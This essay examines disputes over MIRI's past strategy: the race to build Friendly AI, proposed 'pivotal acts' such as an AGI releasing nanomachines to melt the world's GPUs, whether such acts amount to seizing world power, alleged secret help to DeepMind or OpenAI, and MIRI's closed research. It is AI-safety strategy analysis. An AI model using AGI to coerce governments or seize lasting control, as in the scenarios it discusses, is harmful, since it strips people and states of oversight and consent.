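Dai thought much of this also applied to the later plan for a task AGI. Its builders would need less moral philosophy, though they would still depend on answers to unsettled questions about rational choice. He also doubted that any suitable task existed. If the AI burned all the GPUs, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. He knew that Yudkowsky had a different act in mind and thought it had similar problems, but was not sure he was free to discuss it.

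### Byrnes's reply that every alternative was worse

Steven Byrnes answered at length because nobody else had taken the other side, though he noted that he had not been around at the time.

Byrnes began with the race. He considered Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI a separate decision from telling everyone loudly that superintelligence was possible and dangerous. MIRI could have worked on its AI without giving talks or introducing people to investors, and it could have done those things without trying to build anything. He doubted that trying to build the AI had sped anyone up. He thought the publicity probably had brought AGI closer, but it had also helped create the field of alignment, and he generally favoured telling people when their lives are at risk. He pointed out that Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to put more resources into highlighting the dangers.

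This is a strong answer to Dai's last objection. Dai's example of Legg is about the effect of a talk, and in 2000 Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was especially dangerous. To blame the plan itself, Dai would need to name somebody who joined the race because MIRI was in it, and he did not.

Byrnes granted that the other four objections described really bad things, but saw "basically no hope" of avoiding them. In his view, superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, and people were already finding the ideas, so somebody would build it eventually. If governments set up a large international laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, he thought, its procedures would be more democratic, but its staff would still have to invent their own metaethics and would still overlook hidden problems. Some of them would still end up in a position to seize enormous power, and they would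 probably still expose the world to a risk most people did not want. If they waited for everyone's agreement, another group would finish first. He expected the result to be no better than if MIRI had built the AI in 2010, and probably much worse.

He had understood MIRI to be arguing that the plan was very bad but every other plan was even worse. Listing the plan's faults doesn't refute that argument, so he asked Dai for an alternative to compare with it.

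Dai's alternative was to make people more intelligent first. Society could use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of the highest ability, while trying to delay all significant work on AI until they had grown up and could take on the problem. He traced the idea to a 1993 essay by the novelist Vernor Vinge. Around 2011 Justin Shovelain had circulated a document recommending something similar, and reported that most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly did. Dai suspected, without direct evidence, that the idea had faded partly because Yudkowsky was so optimistic about building a Friendly AI directly.

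Byrnes was unconvinced, because most living geniuses do not work on AI safety and he thought they had done more to advance dangerous AI. More geniuses would speed up all research, and the world would reach the same outcome sooner. They would not necessarily be in charge either, since millions of people are already smarter than those who run countries and AI companies. Parents might one day be able to select for good judgment as well as intelligence, but the science did not yet exist, and he saw no reason to expect parents to use it the way Dai hoped.

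Byrnes may well be right about geniuses, but his defence of MIRI also requires that no delay could last long enough to matter. Dai concluded that people should try to pause or slow AI to buy time, whether or not they used that time for embryo selection, and said this was perhaps the same conclusion he had reached twelve years earlier. Byrnes also favoured delay where possible, but did not think it would change the outcome. Any group that wants to build a dangerous technology can say that somebody else will do it anyway, so the claim needs good evidence, but Byrnes offered mainly his own view of how AI will develop.

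### Whether enough checking could justify acting

Another commenter, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who by Dai's account had spent years working towards a task AGI, did not think the plan was bad in principle. In his view, a team could try to solve the problem without being overconfident, use the solution to end the danger if it found one, and build nothing if it did not. He pointed out that many of MIRI's researchers had moved to other things when alignment proved too difficult. If somebody had a real solution, had "triple quadruple checked everything", and had worked out how to govern the result by a sane and moral process, he would want them to go ahead, even with burning the GPUs.

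Dai asked what that process was and whether anyone had written it down. He did not see how there could be one, given that the plan relied on speed and secrecy. He also did not trust the team to catch its own mistakes. Cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to check, then discovered years later that a system was insecure because its proof rested on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is simpler than AI and people have studied it for decades, and a small closed team working on AI would have none of its public scrutiny. Dai thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen well short of working. If they had almost worked, he believed, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

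Benson-Tilsen thought this argument proved too much. Many amateurs are wrongly confident in encryption they designed themselves, but an expert can still know that a system is secure against certain kinds of attack. He accepted that governance, public distrust and extreme concentration of power were very serious concerns, but he did not think they must always prevent a pivotal act, and he could imagine telling a team to go ahead despite them.

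Dai then said he would be more reassured if thousands of world-class researchers did the checking over years or decades, with institutions designed to counteract their biases, as in the open process by which the United States government chooses encryption standards. Even then he would worry about dangers that nobody had thought of. MIRI could not have accepted such a process without giving up its secrecy. The 2017 outline did call for developers to state and check every assumption behind their system's safety, but they would have done the checking themselves.

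Dai was also surprised by Benson-Tilsen's position, because Benson-Tilsen had signed the statement against building superintelligence without scientific agreement and public support. Benson-Tilsen replied that he thought nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one knew how to align it. Dai said he would have been more tempted to excuse MIRI if, while pursuing its plans, it had said that nobody should build AGI, but he could not recall it ever doing so. He did not endorse the argument for building it first, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

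Dai and Benson-Tilsen ended by disagreeing about Yudkowsky. Dai cited an old exchange in which Yudkowsky had said he would not flinch from trying to solve all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI by himself. Dai had asked him at the time how a team with only one philosopher would catch that philosopher's mistakes. He now took this to mean that Yudkowsky would have been willing to launch an AI even if nobody else could check his philosophy. Benson-Tilsen read the exchange and agreed that Yudkowsky seemed overconfident about finding the answers, but saw no sign that Yudkowsky would have believed he had found them when he had not.

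## Whether a pivotal act amounts to taking over the world

Whether a pivotal act amounts to taking over the world depends on the act, because the candidates differ widely in how much control they give and to whom. MIRI's critics often treat "pivotal act" as a polite name for world takeover, and its defenders say the two are quite different, but neither side is right about all the candidates.

### How Yudkowsky defined the terms

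On Arbital, a pivotal act has to "make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky called this a guarded term because he expected people to stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Someone might argue that a machine for checking theorems was pivotal because it would help mathematics, which might help alignment. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude anything that was only one contribution among many. He compared AI research to dealing from a deck containing a few aces. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disaster. Slowing the deal by 1% would not be pivotal, but changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be, even if the dealing continued.

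Under Yudkowsky's definition, taking over the world is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pivotal act, because the definition concerns an act's results, not who holds power afterwards. He listed a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. He counted a large enough increase in human intelligence as pivotal, although it need not give anyone power over a government.

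Few people seem to have used the term this carefully. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Yudkowsky's definition dates from 2015, but the term spread only after 2020, mostly among people who picked it up from context and never read the definition. Some came to use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. The definition also changed in late 2021. Before then, "pivotal" covered events that ruin the future as well as events that save it.

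On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a task AGI as one "intended to follow a series of human-originated orders", each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The operators therefore make the large decisions. The Arbital page warns that such a system "may tempt the users in ways that a Sovereign would not". In 2025 Habryka described the page as public advice on how to build AGI more safely. Taylor quoted the warning to him as an admission that power would be highly concentrated, and Habryka agreed that MIRI had discussed AIs that would be very powerful.

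Yudkowsky (2016), in *Moral hazards in AGI development*, gave "declaring themselves God-Emperors" as an example of what the people directing an AGI might be tempted to do. He did not think appointing overseers would be enough, because they would face the same temptation. He suggested requiring both the programmers and the overseers to agree to a task before the AGI carried it out. Neither group should be able to get around the other in practice. For instance, if the overseers could have the technology rebuilt in a month to obey only them, the programmers' veto would do little to stop them.

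Yudkowsky was evidently worried about abuse of power before MIRI published its strategy. But his rule protects the programmers and overseers from each other and gives no one else a say. MIRI's 2017 outline did not include even this rule.

### Three candidate acts

People in the dispute have discussed at least three pivotal acts in some detail: destroying the world's advanced AI chips, running copies of human researchers at high speed, and banning superintelligence by international agreement. These acts differ in who would hold control and for how long, whether governments would be coerced, and who would have agreed to the act.

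| | Destroying AI chips | Running copied researchers | International ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds control | The AGI's operators | Whoever runs the computers, and perhaps the researchers | The governments that enforce the treaty |
| Coercion of governments | All of them, on this one matter | None at first | Those that refuse to join |
| How long control lasts | Until the operators allow large-scale computing again | Perhaps days or weeks, then as long as the next step requires | Until somebody solves alignment, perhaps decades |
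| Who has agreed | The operators | The operators and, presumably, the researchers | The governments that sign and, to some extent, their voters |

**Destroying the chips.** Yudkowsky imagined an AGI that designs tiny self-replicating machines, which spread through the open air, find the world's GPUs and melt them. Dai objected that people would start making new GPUs the next day. Other readers pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could study how the machines recognise a GPU and design one they would miss. If the operators destroyed the chips just once, they would gain only the time it took everyone else to recover.

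Yudkowsky's fuller version deals with this by making the control continuous. The machines would also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". Whoever could grant the unlock would decide how much computing every country could do. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that an AGI that prevents hostile superintelligences would do so only temporarily "in the nice case", so he did not assume the control would be brief.

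He also conceded that making the machines melt other things, or credibly threatening to, would probably not be much harder. The operators' power would then be limited to chips only by their own restraint.

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would be backing the team. If not, the reader expected the nearest authorities to seize the AGI as soon as the team acted and use it for something else. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not see how anyone could realistically get into a position to perform such an act, even with alignment solved. The best he could suggest was that Hassabis might form a closed team within DeepMind or make an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted that a small country could withstand the pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. Another person replied that Singapore would be a less attractive target with an ally that could find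 and melt arbitrary objects. Even if that is true, the project would then survive by threatening governments with force, which is much of what the critics mean by taking over the world.

In one case, a task AGI copies fifty researchers into computers, where they could do centuries of work within weeks. Yudkowsky wrote that this "would not of itself save the world or destroy it", because the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail.

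This act looks the least like a takeover, since nobody has to coerce a government while the researchers work. But it gives their hosts complete power over fifty people who exist only on the hosts' computers. It also postpones the question of control, because other projects could still build a dangerous AI. The researchers or their hosts would have to decide whether to publish their solution, stop the other projects, or launch a sovereign AI. By then, they might have done centuries more thinking than everyone else. When Taylor described in 2021 how a small group might take over the world, she started from a copied human mind.

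MIRI now campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would leave existing governments in charge and require no AGI. Habryka called such a ban a pivotal act in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, and wrote, "I am working on pivotal acts all day!" He thought people often misunderstood the term to mean taking over the world.

His use of the term is reasonable today, but it is poor evidence of what MIRI meant in 2017. Taylor recalled that MIRI's staff then thought a pivotal act required an aligned task AGI rather than any weaker technology. Yudkowsky still held this view in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He expected that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to do so. He wrote that if all the powerful groups held back together, they would only delay the disaster, unless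 progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that policymakers would agree only if they realised that business as usual would kill their own children. He was asking for governments' consent, which melting their chips would not involve. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects to relying on a single agent for the whole change, and a ban largely avoids that objection because many states would act together.

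A ban would still involve coercion. Governments would have to stop their own companies, inspect computing centres, and deal with any country that refused to join. The ban might also have to last a long time. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argued that a delay counts as pivotal only if there is a plan for using it. A six-year delay would be enough if humanity could solve the problem in that time, but otherwise it would have to last until the work was done.

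According to Tyre, MIRI's plan after a ban was to use biotechnology to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment. They would have to grow up first, so the ban would have to last decades. Tyre presumed they would then carry out something like MIRI's original plan for a sovereign AI. If he is right, governments that sign the treaty would be agreeing to a delay, and somebody would still have to ask them about what comes after it.

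### The act that Yudkowsky would not name

The most disputed example is destroying GPUs, but Yudkowsky used it only as a stand-in. He explained in *AGI Ruin* that he had chosen an act he did not support so that, if anyone was outraged, he could truthfully say he was not advocating it. He called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required.

One reader wondered whether this had ever reassured anyone worried, since Yudkowsky was in effect saying he favoured something else just as extreme. Another said it had reassured them, because it showed that the discussion was theoretical.

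The sceptical reader has the better argument. Yudkowsky said the act he had in mind would be easier to align than melting GPUs, because the AI would not have to hunt for chips all over an unpredictable world. But he also said that the two seemed about equally unacceptable politically.

The secrecy also means that only the few people who know what the act is, including Dai, can say who would control it, how long it would last, or whether it would mean fighting governments. Critics can therefore assume the worst and defenders can call the act narrow, without either being able to show that the other is wrong.

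### The argument over the phrase in 2024

The longest argument about the wording took place in the comments on Ngo's post, after interstice wrote that MIRI had planned to use a god-like AI to take over the world. One participant called this grossly inaccurate because MIRI had wanted an AI just powerful enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Another replied that any such plan was "incredibly power-grabbing by normal standards". This participant argued that it would begin with acts that amount to terrorism and might quickly turn into insurrection, since the government would surely try to make the group hand over its AI. The participant thought this fell only slightly short of trying to take over the world.

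MIRI's defenders accepted that melting all GPUs would require extreme power by historical standards. One of them argued that being able to take over the world is different from doing it. To this defender, "taking over the world" suggested replacing the world's governments, making all the laws, seizing all the resources and perhaps steering humanity's whole future. The defender therefore considered it very misleading to apply the phrase to MIRI without explanation.

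Interstice answered that people can take control of something and then govern it lightly, and proposed saying instead that MIRI wanted a "minimalist, AI-enabled world government" that would only prevent the development of other AIs. A defender rejected this too, because an invincible system could melt any large collection of GPUs and leave every government in place. Interstice agreed that nobody would need to replace the governments, but said the project could block all other AI work, keep its military supremacy to continue doing so, and use coercion and trade to get governments to help or stay out of the way. Interstice compared this to feudalism with a weak central power. The defender still considered it "a very very non-central case" of taking over the world, if it was one at all, and expected the phrase to make most people imagine somebody replacing their governments.

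By then the two were describing almost the same arrangement and disagreed only about whether to call it "taking over the world". The defender is probably right about what most people would imagine on hearing that phrase. But interstice is right that a group able to overrule every government by force, even on a single subject, would have more power than any state has ever had. It would be more accurate to say that the plan required lasting power to overrule every government on AI.

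Other parts of the disagreement are about facts rather than wording. The defender assumed that the operators could enforce one rule and leave everything else alone. The participant who predicted insurrection assumed that governments would resist, so the operators would have to defeat them or give up the AI. Which of them is right depends on the act and on how frightened governments would be. It also matters who would hold the power. One participant objected to the phrase but was less sure than Habryka that MIRI would not have performed a pivotal act itself if it could.

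### How Dai changed his wording

Dai ran into the same difficulty in 2025. He originally wrote in his post that MIRI's Friendly AI was "to take over the world" in order to reduce existential risks, such as human extinction. Habryka objected. When Taylor mentioned task AGI and pivotal acts, Habryka went through the examples on Arbital and said that none of them sounded much like taking over the world.

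Habryka and Taylor then misunderstood each other. He thought she was citing pivotal acts as proof that Dai's sentence was true, and said they did not disagree if she accepted that this had not been MIRI's own plan. She replied that she had meant only that MIRI was encouraging such acts in general, and that its own role was unclear. Habryka accepted that he could not rule out such a plan but still objected strongly to Dai's sentence as a summary.

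Dai edited the sentence after this discussion, and *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* now refers to "MIRI's circa 2013 plan, to build a world-altering Friendly AI". A footnote gives the old wording and credits the two of them with the change. The added date matters as much as the new adjective because it shows which plan Dai meant. He explained that he had meant the plan for a sovereign AI, which he had argued about more than twelve years earlier, whereas Habryka was thinking of the years when he knew MIRI's researchers. "Taking over the world" describes a sovereign AI, which would manage the whole long-term future, much better than it describes the limited tasks that Habryka had quoted from Arbital.

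Dai kept all five of his objections to the plan, so the edit did not weaken his argument. The new sentence still describes MIRI as the builder, which was the part of the old sentence that Habryka had disputed most. Dai could cite Muehlhauser's 2013 statement to support that description for that year, but nobody has produced an equally clear statement about the task AGI of 2017.

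## Whether MIRI secretly helped particular AGI projects

If MIRI did not mean to build the AGI described in its 2017 outline, someone else had to, and MIRI had reason to care a great deal who did. One could therefore suspect that it chose a project and secretly helped it. MIRI certainly influenced the companies trying to build AGI and dealt openly with several of them, but secret help would require giving a chosen project something of value and hiding the relationship.

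Nobody seems to have publicly accused MIRI of secretly helping AGI projects around 2017. Hoffman criticised Open Philanthropy's support for an AGI project in April 2017, but Open Philanthropy had announced that support. Two years later Taylor wrote *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay that Griffes (2019) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. She described a fear that DeepMind, China or somebody else would soon build an unsafe AGI, so "We" had to build one first and discuss strategy in private. She thought there was little evidence for such claims. The passage Griffes quoted does not identify "We", but even if Taylor meant MIRI, she was describing a wish to win the race, not a plan to help another competitor.

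The charge of secret help rests on inference. MIRI was doing much of its research in secret, and it had said that a good outcome would probably require a strategically adequate project. Together, these facts may lead someone to wonder whether MIRI was trying to create such a project inside an existing company.

### The introduction to Peter Thiel

The clearest case of MIRI helping an AGI company dates from 2010, when Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a post on the Millicosm newsletter, retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. The two founders travelled to America, where Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. According to a profile of Yudkowsky in the Indian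 newspaper DT Next, Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Yudkowsky and Soares confirm the main facts in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that MIRI introduced the founders to their first major funder at its conference, and list this among the effects of MIRI's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret".

Yudkowsky's motive for the introduction is harder to establish. Dai looked for it while writing *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* and could not find it. Yudkowsky may have thought DeepMind's founders would be more careful than others. Shortly before starting the company, Legg had proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress. About a decade after the introduction, Yudkowsky said that he considered Hassabis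 more "clueful" than many people and thought even better of Legg. These remarks fit the explanation, but he made them too late for them to be strong evidence of what he thought at the time.

Yudkowsky may also have introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel simply to be helpful, at a conference meant to bring such people together. In 2010 MIRI still regarded building a Friendly AI as its own job, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) lists Thiel among the people who had funded MIRI. If MIRI had seen DeepMind as a dangerous rival, it would hardly have introduced the company to a rich man who supported MIRI's own work. Yudkowsky probably either trusted the founders or did not expect them to get very far.

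Thiel also had his own reasons for investing in DeepMind and does not seem to have been carrying out a plan of MIRI's. According to a LessWrong review of the same biography, he was comfortable investing partly because DeepMind was so clearly contrarian, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because it had become too expensive and mainstream.

The introduction shows that Yudkowsky was once willing to help people who intended to build AGI, and that he misjudged the consequences or gave them too little thought. The introduction happened seven years before the strategy in dispute, so it is poor evidence of how MIRI treated DeepMind in 2017.

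MIRI's connection with the founding of OpenAI is looser. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Yudkowsky and Soares repeat this in their book, but they also write that MIRI's warnings were the ones people "needed to dismiss" if they wanted to build really intelligent machines. Both can be true, because a reader could learn from Yudkowsky that AGI was possible and would change the world, and then reject his view of the danger. Published essays alone could have this influence. It does not suggest that Yudkowsky favoured the company, and his private assessment of OpenAI in November 2017 was scathing.

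### Open dealings with DeepMind and OpenAI

In its December 2017 appeal, MIRI said it aimed "to share new insights and techniques with leading or up-and-coming developer groups" and expected to have more to share as its understanding of alignment improved. It did not name the groups, but it used the plural, and its known contacts that year were with more than one company.

MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes some of these contacts. At a conference at Asilomar, California, Soares had sat on a technical safety panel with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, and had debated Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research group. MIRI staff and a number of leading AI researchers had signed principles that included a caution against arms races. A copy that the Future of Life Institute posted also announces that Jan Leike, a DeepMind researcher, had become a research adviser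 to MIRI.

MIRI's dealings with Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, included a public disagreement. MIRI published some of the reasons its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different approaches, and Taylor then explained the motives for MIRI's approach. MIRI also ran a research workshop on Christiano's agenda that year.

Leike's appointment is the fact most relevant to any suspicion of a hidden channel, since he worked for DeepMind, which Yudkowsky privately considered the obvious candidate for an adequate lead. But his role was to advise MIRI, and MIRI announced it in a public newsletter, which would have been foolish if it were trying to hide a special relationship with DeepMind.

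MIRI and these companies must also have shared a good deal in conversations that nobody recorded. MIRI had said in April that it was working more closely with researchers it knew at the leading laboratories, and people who work together discuss unpublished ideas. Such conversations are private, but calling them secret help would be misleading, because MIRI had announced that it was seeking the relationships. The term would fit if MIRI had secretly given one company important results that it withheld from the others.

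MIRI had a reason to be selective about which projects to help. If only an unusually careful project could use its ideas, as Yudkowsky had suggested to Karnofsky in 2013, it might have made sense for MIRI to concentrate its help on the most careful one it could find. It could also have done this openly, as Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms. Open Philanthropy received no shares. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the organization's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week.

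OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined top researchers, leading work and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It expected most of the benefit to come from close involvement rather than from the money. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

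Open Philanthropy also disclosed its personal connections with OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy did not fully explain the size of the grant, saying that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". But readers could learn who was getting the money, how much, on what terms, and why the decision might be biased.

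This let critics respond within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted an endorsement of its work on both safety and AI development, rather than money. He thought Open Philanthropy was allying itself socially with OpenAI in exchange for the board seat.

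Karnofsky later defended the arrangement in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, part of which appears in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time", and acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had done the world more harm than good.

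Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI, at $1.25 million a year. Its annual grant to OpenAI was eight times as large and more than five times MIRI's whole budget for 2017. Sharing a funder does not make MIRI a party to the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had talked to unnamed safety-focused organisations before deciding, so it may have asked MIRI for an opinion. Even if it did, MIRI would only have been advising a funder that made its decision public.

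### The evidence for and against secret help

The best argument for suspicion is that MIRI had a motive and could have acted without most of its researchers knowing. It wanted an adequate project to exist and might have tried to bring one about by helping a promising company improve its security, leadership or research. Given the secrecy Taylor described in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a MIRI researcher's seeing no sign of an outside partner would be weak evidence that there was none.

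MIRI's statement that no existing project met all its conditions is evidence against the charge but does not refute it, since a group might help an inadequate project in the hope of making it adequate. Yudkowsky's private answer to an AI researcher that November is stronger evidence. If MIRI had been secretly backing a project it trusted, this would have been a natural occasion to recommend it, or at least to be less gloomy about the choices.

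Taylor also recalled proposing at a research retreat that MIRI should persuade people at DeepMind to care about alignment. She remembered others, including Yudkowsky and Soares, calling this naive and thinking it more reasonable to develop precursors to AGI in-house and compete. Yudkowsky did not remember saying this and thought it did not sound like him, but he allowed that such a conversation could have happened. He wrote that he had never been shy about saying "I'd do this if I could" about building AGI first, but that the idea looked less hopeful in 2020 than in 2010.

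That answer supports the view that MIRI wanted to build AGI itself, but it makes a secret partnership with DeepMind less likely. If Taylor's memory is right, MIRI's leaders saw DeepMind as a competitor they could not reason with. Yudkowsky's own account is milder. He thought well of DeepMind's founders but doubted that Hassabis could stop Google from pushing ahead with a dangerous AGI. He also suggested that many of DeepMind's researchers would strongly protest if the company published less.

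MIRI would have defeated the purpose of closing its research if it had given that research to a company full of researchers who expected to publish. It could have avoided this only by working with a small closed team inside the company, and in 2022 Yudkowsky still spoke of such a team as something Hassabis might one day create.

The case that MIRI secretly helped OpenAI is even weaker, given Yudkowsky's low opinion of the company. When MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that the step seemed useful, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. Nothing in his remark suggests inside knowledge, although a secret partner might have said the same.

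It is also unclear what MIRI could have given DeepMind or OpenAI. Its budget was small, so it could have offered little except ideas, and most of its known research was far from the methods those companies were using. A company might have valued advice on security or on whom to put in charge of safety, but MIRI was already offering general advice of that kind to anyone interested.

MIRI therefore probably did not secretly help any AGI project, and nobody has produced direct evidence that it did. The evidence against secret help is indirect, though, and most of it comes from MIRI's own leaders. That evidence is stronger in the case of DeepMind and OpenAI than in the case of a small startup unknown to outsiders.

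A single document could confirm the charge, such as an email in which a MIRI executive sent unpublished results to one company and asked it to conceal their source. A consulting contract or confidentiality agreement with an AGI developer would justify further questions, though companies sign such agreements for ordinary reasons. MIRI's tax filings could reveal large payments to another organisation, but not ideas shared in conversation.

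Ruling out secret help would take much more evidence. MIRI would have to show an outsider what its closed projects produced between 2017 and 2020 and who received the results, and the outsider would need to check this with people at the companies. MIRI's executives would be the most useful witnesses, because they must have known about more of the secret projects than any one researcher did. Leike and Christiano could say what MIRI told them and whether it asked them to keep that from their colleagues.

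## Closed research and the problem of checking MIRI's claims

Outsiders cannot settle most of these disputes because the research that might settle them is private. In November 2018, MIRI announced that its work would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Outsiders then had to rely mainly on what MIRI's staff chose to say about whether it was building an AI, helping someone else build one, or doing neither.

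### What MIRI closed, and why

The policy covered most of MIRI's research, but it mattered most for the engineering programme that began in 2017, which MIRI described only in outline. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training modern AI, in which a computer adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to improve its answers. People can build a very capable system this way without understanding how it works. MIRI hoped to find an equally widely applicable method that produced systems people could understand and aim at a chosen task. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They did not expect to match existing methods on speed or ease of use.

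This outline fits both accounts of MIRI's intentions. MIRI hoped to pass its understanding to "those who will need it" before anyone built AGI, which suggests that others would build it. But a working replacement for gradient descent would also have been a new way to build powerful AI, giving whoever had it first a head start.

MIRI's main reason for secrecy was that a theory of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. It gave interval arithmetic as an example of the kind of discovery that would be safe to publish. This method calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster. MIRI's other example was probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in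 advance which of these its own ideas would resemble, so it preferred to wait before releasing them, perhaps for a very long time.

The worry had already affected its researchers' thinking. Soares wrote in the announcement that he and others tended to flinch from new ideas when they had not yet worked out whether those ideas could help somebody build AGI. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, people reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. The policy would let researchers have an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. MIRI's evidence for this benefit was how researchers said they felt, which does not show that their ideas were better.

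MIRI also thought that explaining half-finished work was a poor use of time. It compared its research to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists could safely ignore the notes and wait for the equations.

These reasons depend on different assumptions about when AGI will arrive. MIRI said it was in a hurry, which makes most sense if AGI is near. But it acknowledged that the danger of speeding up other people's work mattered less in that case, because a new theory would have little time to influence that work. Its staff disagreed about the date, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

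MIRI continued to publish some of its more theoretical research, especially on how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published work on how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative" of its research overall, so nobody could use it to judge the closed research.

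In the announcement, MIRI said it expected the policy to make recruitment and collaboration harder, slow the progress of other researchers who would lack its ideas, and make it harder for potential donors to judge whether the work deserved support. MIRI thought these drawbacks would be substantial, but that the policy would still speed up its own research considerably.

MIRI also wanted to be able to choose who saw each result, with possible recipients including the general public, other closed safety groups, and groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Some suspected that MIRI secretly helped a particular project. Its announced policy would have allowed it to share results privately with a favoured group, and outsiders would have had no way of noticing.

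### The result of the programme

The programme lasted about two more years. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI told subscribers in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the research back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

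Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. Soares gave no technical details that would let a reader decide among the three explanations, so researchers elsewhere could not tell from his account whether to avoid the theory or whether they might succeed where MIRI had failed.

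The admission is evidence of MIRI's honesty. An institute that used secrecy to hide a lack of results would have had little reason to announce that its main project had failed, especially while it depended on donations. MIRI cancelled its formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors once it had firmer plans.

The failure is weaker evidence of what MIRI had wanted to do if the research succeeded. Soares wrote that the field should look for projects with a real chance of getting the first AGI systems built on foundations that people could align, but he did not say who would build those systems. Outsiders also cannot tell whether secrecy sped up the work, as MIRI had predicted, because there is no open version of the project to compare it with. MIRI cited its slow progress as part of the reason it lost hope.

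### Taylor's objection to private strategy

Jessica Taylor published *The AI Timelines Scam* in July 2019, eight months after the announcement. In the passage Griffes quoted, she argued that people who claim others will soon build a weapon and kill them with it are also claiming that they deserve resources and are justified in building a weapon of their own. If they add that strategy is too dangerous to discuss openly, they can ask for money and trust while keeping anyone else from checking whether the threat is real.

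Taylor did not mean that everyone involved was consciously lying. In the comments, she said she did not know how aware Bernie Madoff was of deceiving people, but thought his investment fraud worked the same way regardless. A critic replied that it was unfair to call somebody's honest but biased reasoning a scam, and that one could write a similar essay about almost any opinion. He added that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, which do not sell AI. Another commenter answered that nonprofits benefit from alarm too, because people need experts to guide them through a dangerous new technology.

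The forecasting part of Taylor's essay has held up poorly. She said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. AI has since advanced much faster than sceptics expected in 2019. One commenter who had shared some of her doubts wrote six years later that AI's boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their motives. But people can use even a correct forecast to excuse secrecy, and Taylor's point about checking MIRI's claims does not depend on when AGI arrives.

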